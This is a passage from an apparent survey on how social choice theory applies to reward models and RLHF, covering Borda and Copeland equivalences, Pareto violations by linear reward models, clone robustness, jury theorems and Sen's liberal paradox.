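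*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that asking each person to pick the best of three responses just once can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, if there are enough people and the questions vary enough. It assumes that each person's value for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar result without known features, but assumes that values follow a normal distribution across the population and has to fix its overall scale by convention. The method also learns which preferences go together, so a person's past choices can help predict what they will think of a new response.

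According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), asking each person for two ordinary comparisons is also enough to recover the full distribution of preferences, as is asking one question about whether they strongly prefer a response. A single ordinary comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest total value. Ge and colleagues make stronger assumptions than Gölz and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict this one. They assume that values are again weighted sums of known features, that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features, and that everyone's weights have the same overall size, so nobody can care less about everything than other people do. This last assumption supplies the comparison between people that Arrow refused to make, and people's answers can't confirm it.

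*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long people take to choose. It uses a model from psychology in which a person accumulates evidence for one option or the other and decides when the evidence reaches a threshold. Stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. In one version of the model, a preference four times as strong roughly halves the average decision time. A developer can estimate the population's average preference from one anonymous answer per person by giving each choice a weight that depends on how quickly the person made it.

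The method performed well on simulated data and on real choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, however. The method also assumes that everybody has the same threshold, so an annotator who checks every fact before answering would look nearly indifferent, and one who clicks quickly to finish would seem to care a great deal. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for different thresholds and for the time people spend reading.

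### Deciding what to maximize

Even perfect information about everybody's preferences wouldn't settle which response is best. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues compare response A, worth 2 to everyone, with response B, worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 2 | 2 |
| Value to the worst-off person | 2 | 1 |
| Product of two people's values, one from each half | 4 | 3 |

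Economists call the product of people's values Nash welfare. It falls when a fixed total is divided less equally. If B were worth 3.5 to the first half and 1 to the second, its average would rise to 2.25 and a utilitarian would choose it, but Nash welfare and the worst-off measure would still favor A. If B were worth 5 to the first half and 1 to the second, Nash welfare would also favor B, and only the worst-off measure would favor A.

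Developers can also set the balance explicitly. Ge and colleagues consider scoring each response by its average value minus $\alpha$ times the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's values are spread. When B is worth 3.5 and 1, its standard deviation is 1.25, so A scores higher whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.2. Developers can't learn the spread from one comparison per person, but they can from two. Choosing $\alpha$ means deciding how much inequality should count against a response, which is a moral question that better data about people's preferences for A and B can't answer.

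## The voting rule implicit in training on human feedback

Developers who train a model on human feedback choose a formula for fitting scores to people's comparisons. When people disagree, that formula determines whose preferences prevail, as a voting rule does. Yet developers rarely discuss voting rules or how much inequality should count against a response.

### From comparisons to Borda scores

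Researchers call the usual formula for reward models the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. In shorter notation, it puts the chance of a person preferring response $y$ to response $z$ at $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. If $n_{yz}$ people prefer $y$ to $z$, developers look for the scores that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss:

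$$L(r)=\sum_{y\neq z} n_{yz}\,\log\left(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}\right)$$

Each preference for $y$ over $z$ adds a large penalty if $z$ has a much higher score, and almost none if $y$ does.

Suppose that all $n$ people compare every pair of responses, and that each response can have any score. At the minimum, a small change in $r(y)$ must leave the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero and using $n_{yz}+n_{zy}=n$ gives:

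$$\sum_{z\neq y} n_{yz}=n\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$$

The left side counts how often people rank another response below $y$, which is $y$'s Borda score. The right side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $y$. If we also count a comparison of $y$ with itself as half a win, every response is compared with the same set of responses, so a response with a higher fitted score must have more predicted wins. The fitted scores therefore rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count.

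Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on the model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF. It adds a small penalty on large scores, because a response that wins every comparison would otherwise have no finite best score. With this penalty, the scores still rank responses in the same order as the Borda count.

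For the 23 evaluators, the best fit gives A a score of 0, B a score of 0.23 and C a score of 0.29.

| Comparison | Evaluators who agree | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 48% | 56% |
| C over A | 65% | 57% |
| C over B | 43% | 51% |

The reward model predicts the wrong majority in two of the three comparisons, but it gets each response's overall win rate right. C, for example, wins 54 percent of its comparisons both on the ballots and in the predictions. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF would train the language model to give C every time, even though 13 of the 23 evaluators prefer B to C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also concludes that, without this penalty, RLHF trains a model to always give the Borda winner.

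Developers don't usually collect every comparison equally often. If they draw the two responses in each comparison at random from some pool, a response's Borda score becomes its average win rate against that pool. Here C leads because it beats A much more often than B does. If A makes up less than 3/11 of the pool, B overtakes C, even if nobody's preferences change. Adding near-duplicates of a response can shift the result in the same way.

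With full data and unrestricted scores, the Bradley–Terry method, like the Borda count, meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Taking a majority vote first

Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count becomes Copeland's rule when developers keep only the majority's answer about each pair. Each comparison is then a complete win or a complete loss, so the average success of a response depends only on how many others it beats. The 23 ballots produce a three-way tie under this rule, so the reward model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. C's 15 to 8 victory over A counts the same as A's 12 to 11 victory over B.

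Suppose one of the evaluators who rank CAB switches to CBA. This makes B the Condorcet winner. Majority labels then give the ranking BCA, while individual labels leave B and C tied. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but the Borda count does not always do so. Under Copeland's rule, however, the switch moves B from a tie with C to a place above C, even though no evaluator changed their mind about B and C, so Copeland's rule violates independence too.

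Unlike Nash learning from human feedback, neither method can represent a cycle, as Liu and colleagues note.

### What the Borda count rewards

The Borda count favors responses that many people find acceptable over responses that divide them, and it can reject a majority's first choice. In the color experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red gets seven points and blue gets six, which is why the RLHF model favored red.

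The reward model favors red even when the majority strongly prefers blue, though red might seem a fair compromise if that preference were slight. Suppose the three people value blue at 10, red at 2 and green at 0, while the other two value red at 3, green at 1 and blue at 0. Blue wins a majority vote and has a total value of 30, compared with 12 for red. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average value even when a majority agrees with the average-value ranking on every pair.

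Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda score is the average of its percentile positions in people's own rankings. A person's favorite therefore gets the same credit whether they slightly prefer it or badly need it. In their example, high school students, most of them from high-income families, compare a college adviser chatbot's answers. The majority would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps most students slightly but badly hurts those who need the money. But the researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

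The "voters" can also be different instructions to annotators. In a dataset from Anthropic, people judged half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then checked whether each model scored harmful answers above safe ones in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

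| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks because such answers are often more helpful than a refusal. The researchers then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, to represent disagreement between the two standards. When they judged responses by the bottom of the range, the harmful answer scored higher on only 13.4 percent of the jailbreaks, with 66.2 percent agreement on helpfulness. Judging by the average gave 32.1 percent, worse than the ordinary reward model, so the improvement came from being cautious about disputed responses.

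### Overruling a unanimous preference

The match with the Borda count assumes that each response can have any score. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. The simplest version is linear, with a weight for each feature. This limits the rankings it can produce. If three responses differ only in length, for example, a linear reward model can rank them from longest to shortest or the reverse, but it can't put the one of middle length first.

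Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this restriction can make a reward model break weak Pareto, which every standard voting rule for ranking alternatives in their comparison satisfies. A small example shows how. Suppose a developer scores four responses by length and clarity:

| Response | Length in hundreds of words | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
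| W | 3 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Z is Y with one confusing word removed. Two thirds of the evaluators want detail and clarity, giving one point for every hundred words and two for a full unit of clarity. They rank the responses WXZY, from best to worst. The other third care only about brevity and rank them ZYXW, so everybody prefers Z to Y.

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model gives about 0.33 points per hundred words and 0.21 per unit of clarity. Z then loses 0.0033 points for being shorter and gains only 0.0021 for being clearer, so it scores below Y. If each response could have its own score, Z would score higher.

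The other five comparisons, on which the evaluators disagree, largely determine the weights. Changing the weights enough to put Z above Y would make the predictions for those comparisons worse. Because Y and Z are so similar, the reward model can't predict a clear preference between them without exaggerating the much larger differences in other comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement between people keeps the weights from growing too large, and comparisons that are common or involve large differences have more influence over how the budget is divided.

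The theorem applies to any convex loss that never decreases as a mistake gets larger, and to strictly convex losses in general, as long as some score gap gives a lower loss than a tie. With every such loss, a linear reward model can contradict a unanimous preference for some sets of responses and evaluators. The model can also fail to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when suitable weights would produce it. In the example, the majority's ranking is WXZY, and the larger group's weights would produce it. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the original proof, but say the corrected proof still establishes the theorem.

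Ge and colleagues show that a loss that uses only the majority's answer to each comparison finds the majority ranking when a linear model can produce it. But every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote can overrule a unanimous preference. Such a rule treats a unanimous vote the same as a narrow majority, so when it has to contradict one of them, it may contradict the unanimous one.

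Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each step, it considers only the responses that a linear model can put in that place without violating a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most head-to-head wins. For the four responses, it returns WXZY. The rule agrees with the majority ranking when a linear model can produce it, and puts a majority's first choice first. But to guarantee that a suitable ranking exists, they assume that a linear function can describe each person's preferences.

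### More flexible reward models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists with two more flexible kinds of reward model. It occurs with polynomials of any fixed degree, which can represent curves and interactions between features, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of their weights is suitably limited. Three evaluators and two features are enough for it to occur.

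For a polynomial of degree $d$, the example uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is four for a linear model, eight for a quadratic and 112 for degree ten. The extra responses constrain the polynomial so tightly that correcting a small error makes the rest of the fit worse. A larger model could fit any particular example, but a longer list of responses could make that model fail too. The result doesn't show how often large reward models make this mistake on ordinary data.

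Large groups of annotators also seldom agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more for constitutional AI, where a few principles take the place of voters. A response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher score. Developers would have trouble defending that score as a compromise between principles, because the other response is better on both.

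Hollender and Kraiczy also found that better-balanced data can restore unanimity for linear reward models. In the ideal case, the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features equally, and the two responses in each comparison always differ by the same overall amount. The fitted weights are then proportional to the average of people's weights, after each person's weights are rescaled to the same overall size. In the example, this gives a weight of about −0.04 for length and 0.60 for clarity, so Z now beats Y, as everyone wants.

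But X also beats W, because X is shorter and equally clear, even though two thirds of the evaluators prefer W. Balanced data therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with majorities. It would also be hard to collect, because developers compare responses that a language model produces, and these won't vary equally in every direction.

### Training toward other voting rules

Developers could instead change the loss so that it corresponds to another voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose one based on the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. For a preference for $y$ over $z$, the loss is:

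$$\sigma\left(-\frac{r(y)-r(z)}{\tau}\right)$$

When $\tau$ is very small, the loss is close to 1 if $z$ has the higher score and close to 0 if $y$ does. The sum of these losses is approximately the number of preferences that a ranking contradicts. On the 23 ballots, BCA contradicts the fewest preferences, three fewer than the Bradley–Terry ranking CBA.

A second loss is meant to reproduce Copeland's rule by limiting how much a large score gap can count. An and colleagues prove that it identifies the majority's choice in any single pair. This doesn't guarantee Copeland's result across several pairs, because the loss still adds up individual answers, so a wide majority counts for more than a narrow one. On the 23 ballots, with only a small penalty on large scores, it yields BCA instead of Copeland's three-way tie.

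They tested both losses on simulated preferences among five, seven or nine alternatives, each with its own unrestricted score. When they mixed groups with different preferences, the Bradley–Terry method often failed to choose the Condorcet winner, while the Kemeny loss always chose it. The simulations don't show whether these losses work for large language models. The Kemeny loss may also be harder to train with, because when a response's score is far too low, small changes to the score barely change the loss, which gives little indication of how to correct the mistake.

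Nasipuri and colleagues try to enforce unanimity and majority preferences directly. They add a correction to the linear formula's score for each response and use linear programming, an optimization method, to keep the corrections small. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them but keeps every unanimous preference. A reward model can't use individual corrections for responses it has never seen, so a second version also penalizes the linear formula whenever it contradicts a preference without the corrections.

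They tested the linear formulas on people's rankings of AI-written statements from the Habermas Machine experiments. Each trial used 500 questions, with four statements per question and 768 numerical features per statement.

| Share of preferences contradicted | Linear Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All preferences enforced | 17.51% | 1.39% |

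The new method was also faster, taking about 12 minutes instead of 50. It has an advantage on this test because it was designed to avoid these contradictions, while the Bradley–Terry method is designed to predict how many people prefer each response. The figures also measure agreement with the rankings used for fitting, so they don't show how either method would perform on new statements. Still, they show that a linear formula can match far more of these preferences than it does when fitted with the usual loss.

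### More detail, less coherence

Richer features let a reward model distinguish more responses, but they can also expose disagreements that no set of scores can represent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from forcing inconsistent group preferences into a single set of scores.

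In their example, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the reward model scores responses only on a feature that A and C share, it has to give them the same score. If it can distinguish all three, matching these preferences would require each response to score about 0.69 points higher than the next in the cycle. The three differences must add up to zero because the cycle ends where it began, but these would add up to 2.08.

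The best fit predicts an even split on every pair with or without the extra feature, so the total error is the same and only the reason for it changes. More generally, adding features can't worsen a reward model's best possible fit to the same complete data, because the model doesn't have to use them. The tradeoff is still a reason to doubt that richer features will resolve disagreement.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated preferences and on people's judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As they added features, the error from failing to distinguish responses fell and the error from inconsistent preferences rose. The total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Adding features can't make the best possible fit worse, so any increase in total error beyond that point must come from limits on the scores or from imperfect fitting. A developer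 who uses fewer features to avoid cycles also decides which differences between responses people can express a preference about.

### From scores to behavior

A good ranking of responses doesn't guarantee that the trained model will behave accordingly. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also matters, both in RLHF and in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. If training could set the probability of every response separately, the result would be:

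$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$, and $k$ controls how strongly training follows the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda ranking determines which responses gain the most relative to their starting probabilities, not which end up most likely.

Suppose the starting model gives B 80 percent of the time, and A and C 10 percent each. With the scores fitted to the 23 ballots and $k=10$:

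| Response | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| B | 0.23 | 80% | 81% |
| C | 0.29 | 10% | 18% |

C has the highest score, but the trained model still gives B most of the time. If $k$ were 100 instead, C's small lead over B would give it about 98 percent of the probability. The strength of training can therefore matter as much as the voting rule.

Some standards for elections are harder to apply to reward models. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that the requirement to elect a majority's first choice has no clear equivalent, because a reward model scores responses instead of electing one. For Condorcet winners, it proposes requiring that the winner's score exceed every other response's score by a minimum margin. But a margin that is large enough for one starting model may be too small for another, so developers also have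 to check how often the trained model gives each response.

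## How the properties worth demanding depend on the decision

Developers who borrow a standard from elections have to check that it suits what they are deciding. Conitzer and colleagues advise researchers to work out which properties matter for a particular use of AI instead of studying every property in the literature. Giving up a property does little harm if it doesn't matter for the decision.

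### Questions of fact

Suppose the 23 evaluators have to judge whether a chatbot's statement about a drug is true. There are only two possible answers, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. The evaluators also share the goal of getting the answer right, so accuracy matters most.

Condorcet proved in 1785 that majorities can be very accurate. His jury theorem assumes that each person has the same probability $p$ of being right, that $p$ is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so one person's success or failure tells us nothing about anyone else's. For an odd number of people $n$, the chance that the majority is right is:

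$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

This chance rises toward 100 percent as the group grows. Suppose each person is right 60 percent of the time. In a group of three, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$, so the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. A majority of 23 people is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

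Real votes are seldom independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that even a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Suppose the evaluators all consult the same medical website. It is helpful on 80 percent of questions, where each evaluator is right 70 percent of the time, and misleading on the other 20 percent, where each is right only 30 percent of the time. A majority vote among 23 evaluators is then right about 79 percent of the time, and no group of any size can exceed 80 percent. The developer would gain more from evaluators who use different sources than from a bigger group.

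Evaluators also differ in ability, and adding weak ones can make a majority less reliable. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush looked for the best rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which considers people with the same objectives but different abilities, such as the heads of a firm's departments. They proved that the best rule is a weighted majority. As *Ranking of weighted majority rules* states the result, a person who is right with probability $p_i$ should have the weight:

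$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The formula follows from how evidence accumulates. If a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, a vote for "true" from someone who is right 90 percent of the time makes it nine times as likely to be true as false. Independent votes multiply these odds, so their logarithms add. A pharmacist who is right 90 percent of the time therefore deserves about 5.4 times the weight of a layperson who is right 60 percent of the time, and someone who is right half the time deserves no weight.

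In a group of one such pharmacist and four laypeople, the pharmacist should decide alone. The group would then be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent if all five had equal votes. With six laypeople, the pharmacist's answer should still win unless all six disagree with it. Anonymity, the equal treatment of voters, is therefore not worth demanding here. Conitzer and colleagues add that evaluators who influence one another may deserve less weight than the same number of independent evaluators, because their votes aren't separate pieces of evidence.

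The best rule may also favor one answer. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* covers simple majorities, rule by a single expert, weighted votes and rules biased toward one option. Suppose approving a false statement about a drug is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one. If all 23 evaluators are right 60 percent of the time and vote independently, the developer should approve the statement only if at least 15 of them think it is true.

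A developer could estimate each evaluator's accuracy by including some questions with known answers. Weights are harder to justify in a public vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that stand-ins for competence, such as a university degree, may be misleading. It also describes the philosopher David Estlund's argument that people can object to being ruled by supposedly wiser citizens when nobody can identify the wiser ones beyond reasonable doubt. That objection is much weaker against weighting the judgments of hired fact-checkers, because they don't rule anyone.

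The jury theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer before anyone votes. "Is this dose safe for an adult?" has one, but people disagree about whether "Should a chatbot discuss this drug with teenagers?" does. A developer who leaves both questions to experts settles the second, a dispute about values, by treating it as a question of fact.

### Rules that bind every user

Suppose a company asks its chatbot's users whether the chatbot should write political advertisements. Experts can tell them how such advertisements affect elections, but anonymity matters here because everyone has to live with the rule and no test can show that some users' judgments about acceptable risks are worth more than others'.

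Bachmann and colleagues doubt that equal treatment is always appropriate, because an AI system may affect some people much more than others. A rule on how a chatbot describes disabilities matters more to disabled people than to most other users. Giving them more weight would be a judgment about fairness, unlike the pharmacist's extra weight, which depended on a record of correct answers. Bachmann and colleagues want people to set these weights democratically too, perhaps through a council that deliberates with advice from experts, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override public input.

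A company can also satisfy anonymity in a useless way, by ignoring everyone equally. Bachmann and colleagues therefore turn to participation, the property that nobody ever gets a worse result by taking part. Instant runoff lacks it. On the 23 evaluators' ballots, C drops out first and A wins, which is the worst result for the nine people who rank BCA. If four of those nine had stayed at home, B would have had only five first places and dropped out instead. C would then have beaten A by 11 to 8, so the four got a worse result by voting. Plurality and the Borda count avoid this problem, because an honest ballot never gives more points to an alternative the voter likes less.

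Equal votes can leave the same people on the losing side every time. If 12 of the 23 evaluators agree about everything, they can win a hundred majority votes in a row. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a standard of proportionality under which a group that makes up a certain share of the stakeholders should influence at least that share of the decisions. By this standard, the other 11 should influence about 48 of the hundred. A company that revises many rules over several years could keep track of who has lost before, but proportionality offers little help with a single rule that applies to everyone.

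Neutrality, the equal treatment of alternatives, is easier to give up. Users and businesses build habits and products around an existing rule, and frequent changes disrupt them. If B is in force and the company puts A to a vote against it, A wins by 12 to 11, but a single change of mind would reverse the result. A two-thirds requirement for changing the rule would keep B in place. It would also stop the company from moving from rule to rule around the majority cycle, since none of the majorities in the cycle reaches two thirds.

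But if the company wrote the existing rule, a two-thirds requirement protects the company's own choice. If the company had started with C, the evaluators would be stuck with it, even though 13 of them prefer B. It would be fairer to treat all the options equally in the first vote and require a larger majority only for later changes. The rule could also expire after a few years, which would force a new vote on equal terms.

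### Open votes online

When anyone can join a vote over the internet, counting every vote equally gives equal weight to accounts rather than to people. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part several times under different names. Conitzer and colleagues use this as an example of a property whose importance depends on the setting, since it matters in an online vote but not when a university's faculty members meet in a room and raise their hands.

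Ordinary voting rules are easy to exploit in this way. A beats B by 12 to 11 among the evaluators, but one supporter of B can make it 13 to 12 for B by opening two extra accounts. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out gains from lying on a single ballot. Even a random dictatorship, which follows one randomly drawn ballot, gives people a reason to submit more ballots. With 23 extra accounts, one supporter of B could raise B's chance of winning from 39 to 70 percent.

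Some rules give people no reason to create extra accounts. For example, if the company changes its policy only when no account objects, people who want the change gain nothing from extra accounts, because more votes in favor can't cancel an objection. People who oppose the change can already block it with one account. But this rule also lets any troll block any change. More generally, if the number of accounts on each side doesn't affect the outcome, the number of people on each side can't affect it either.

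Changing who can vote therefore makes more sense than looking for a cleverer rule. A university can give each student one ballot through its existing login system. A company could check identities or invite a random sample of users. Identity checks cost money, may expose private information and can exclude people without documents, while a random sample means that not everyone who cares can join. Once each participant has only one ballot, the organizers can choose a rule for its other properties.

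### Choosing among generated responses

A language model can increase the number of alternatives in a vote, much as false accounts increase the number of voters. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group choosing where to have dinner. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52 percent to 48. Then somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Nobody cares much about the floor, but half of the restaurant's supporters rank one floor first and half rank the other first. Under plurality, each floor gets 26 percent, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48.

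In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as alternatives that every voter ranks together, with no other alternative between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding a clone never changes whether an alternative outside the group wins, or which one, though it may change which clone wins. Instant runoff has this property. It would eliminate one floor, and that floor's supporters would move to the other, which would win by 52 to 48. Ranked pairs also has the property, but neither rule meets Arrow's much more demanding independence condition.

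A side can gain under the Borda count by adding a copy of its own option. Suppose B′ is a paraphrase of B that all 23 evaluators like exactly as much as B, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Response | Borda score without B′ | Borda score with B′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 32 |
| B | 24 | 35.5 |
| B′ | | 35.5 |
| C | 25 | 35 |

B overtakes C because more people prefer B to C than C to B, and the copy makes that comparison count twice. Because reward models can act like the Borda count, a developer could change which answer a model ranks highest just by sampling one more paraphrase.

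Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the idea to near-duplicates, such as two responses that differ by one synonym. They call a training method robust if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the learned scores as little as we like and gives the two nearly the same score. They prove that the standard method is not robust, even with exact data on how often people prefer each response to every other.

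Their remedy represents each response as a point in a space of possible responses and gives less weight to responses in crowded areas. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In one example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners. They then add a near-copy of the response at (1, 1).

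| Position of response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of the original's weight, and the other two responses lose only a little. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. If B and B′ shared B's original weight, a win over either would count only as part of a win over B, and C would stay ahead. Procaccia and colleagues prove that their method is robust if similar responses have similar value to each person.

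Procaccia and colleagues also tried the standard and weighted methods on answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard method gave its highest average score to answers about romance. After the researchers added near-copies, it favored answers about art. The weighted method's scores stayed roughly the same. The researchers chose this case to show how the problem can arise, and say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

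The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method saves developers from finding every duplicate, but developers must still specify when two responses count as close. A measure based mainly on subject matter might treat a friendly and a hostile description of the same politician as near-copies and split one response's weight between them. A strange response that nobody wants could also get a large weight because nothing else in the data resembles it. Developers could test several measures and check whether the ranking changes.

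### Matters that concern one user

Some choices seem to be nobody else's business. In 1970, Amartya Sen argued that if you want pink walls in your home, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. He then proved that this modest idea conflicts with weak Pareto.

His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three possible outcomes: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

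| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude gets to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody read it, which rules out giving it to him. Lewd gets to make the same choice about his own reading and would rather read the book, which rules out leaving it unread. But both of them would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so weak Pareto rules out giving it to Lewd, and no option is left.

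Sen's theorem, which generalizes the example, is that no rule can satisfy unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and minimal liberalism together. Unrestricted domain means that the rule picks at least one alternative for every possible profile of preferences. Weak Pareto here means that the rule never picks an alternative when there is another that everyone strictly prefers. Minimal liberalism means that at least two people are each decisive over some pair of alternatives, so whenever such a person strictly prefers one alternative in their pair, the rule doesn't pick the other.

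To prove it, we need a profile that rules out every alternative. The two people's pairs may be the same, share one alternative, or share none, and the table gives a suitable profile for each case. Everyone else has the same ranking as person 1, and any further alternatives go at the bottom of every ranking.

| Person 1's pair | Person 2's pair | Person 1's ranking | Person 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
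| x, y | x, y | x, y | y, x |
| x, y | y, z | z, x, y | y, z, x |
| x, y | z, w | w, x, y, z | y, z, w, x |

If the pairs are the same, person 1 rules out y and person 2 rules out x. If they share one alternative, person 1 rules out y, person 2 rules out z, and weak Pareto rules out x because everyone prefers z to it. If they have nothing in common, person 1 rules out y, person 2 rules out w, and weak Pareto rules out x and z because everyone prefers w to x and y to z. Weak Pareto also rules out any alternatives that everyone ranks at the bottom. The rule then has nothing to pick, which contradicts unrestricted domain. The proof uses neither independence nor a transitive collective ranking, so giving up those conditions doesn't avoid the problem.

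Mishra applies the theorem to RLHF with an example in which two evaluators rank three things a model might say about a political party. Output 1 is that the party is fascist, output 2 is that it isn't, and output 3 is that its agenda is complicated and fits neither description. The first evaluator ranks them 3, 1, 2, and the second 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets the first evaluator decide between outputs 1 and 3 and the second between outputs 2 and 3, and concludes that respecting both choices conflicts with weak Pareto.

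These rankings, however, create no conflict. The first evaluator's choice rules out output 1, and the second's rules out output 3. Both evaluators prefer output 3 to output 1, so weak Pareto also rules out output 1. It doesn't rule out output 2, because that is the second evaluator's favorite. The model can give output 2 without violating any of Sen's conditions.

In Sen's original pattern, the first evaluator would rank the outputs 3, 1, 2 and the second would rank them 1, 2, 3. Both would then prefer output 1 to output 2, and every output would be ruled out. But this doesn't fit Mishra's story, in which the second evaluator strongly rejects the claim that the party is fascist and so would be unlikely to rank output 1 first.

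Another problem with the example, which different rankings wouldn't solve, is that what a model tells all its users about a political party isn't a private matter for any one evaluator. Sen's theorem fits better if each user controls a setting on their own chatbot. Suppose Ann and Ben can each decide whether their own chatbot swears. Ann dislikes swearing, but would rather put up with it herself than let Ben have it. Ben enjoys it, but would enjoy Ann's discomfort even more. If they rank the options as Prude and Lewd do, and each chooses their own setting, only Ben's chatbot will swear, although both would prefer that only Ann's did.

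Few people would conclude that the developer should choose Ann's and Ben's settings for them. The conflict arises only because Ann and Ben care about each other's chatbots. If each cared only about their own, both could have what they wanted. A developer can therefore protect personal choices and give up weak Pareto where a unanimous preference depends on what people want for each other's chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sen thought weak Pareto might be too strong a requirement on moral grounds.

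Mishra infers that a democratic method can respect the private ethical preferences of at most one evaluator, so developers should build models for particular groups. The theorem shows only that no rule can respect two people's personal choices for every possible profile without sometimes violating weak Pareto, and many profiles create no conflict. Smaller groups don't remove the conflict either, since it can arise between just two people, like Ann and Ben.

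### Separate settings and separate systems

Individual settings help in a different way, by turning some collective choices into private ones. If the 23 evaluators were choosing a tone for their own chatbots, eight could have A, nine B and six C. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner party that splits up so each group can go to its favorite restaurant. Developers could divide people in advance, for instance by country, or collect feedback first and then group people with similar views. A group that thinks an existing system serves it badly could also build its own.

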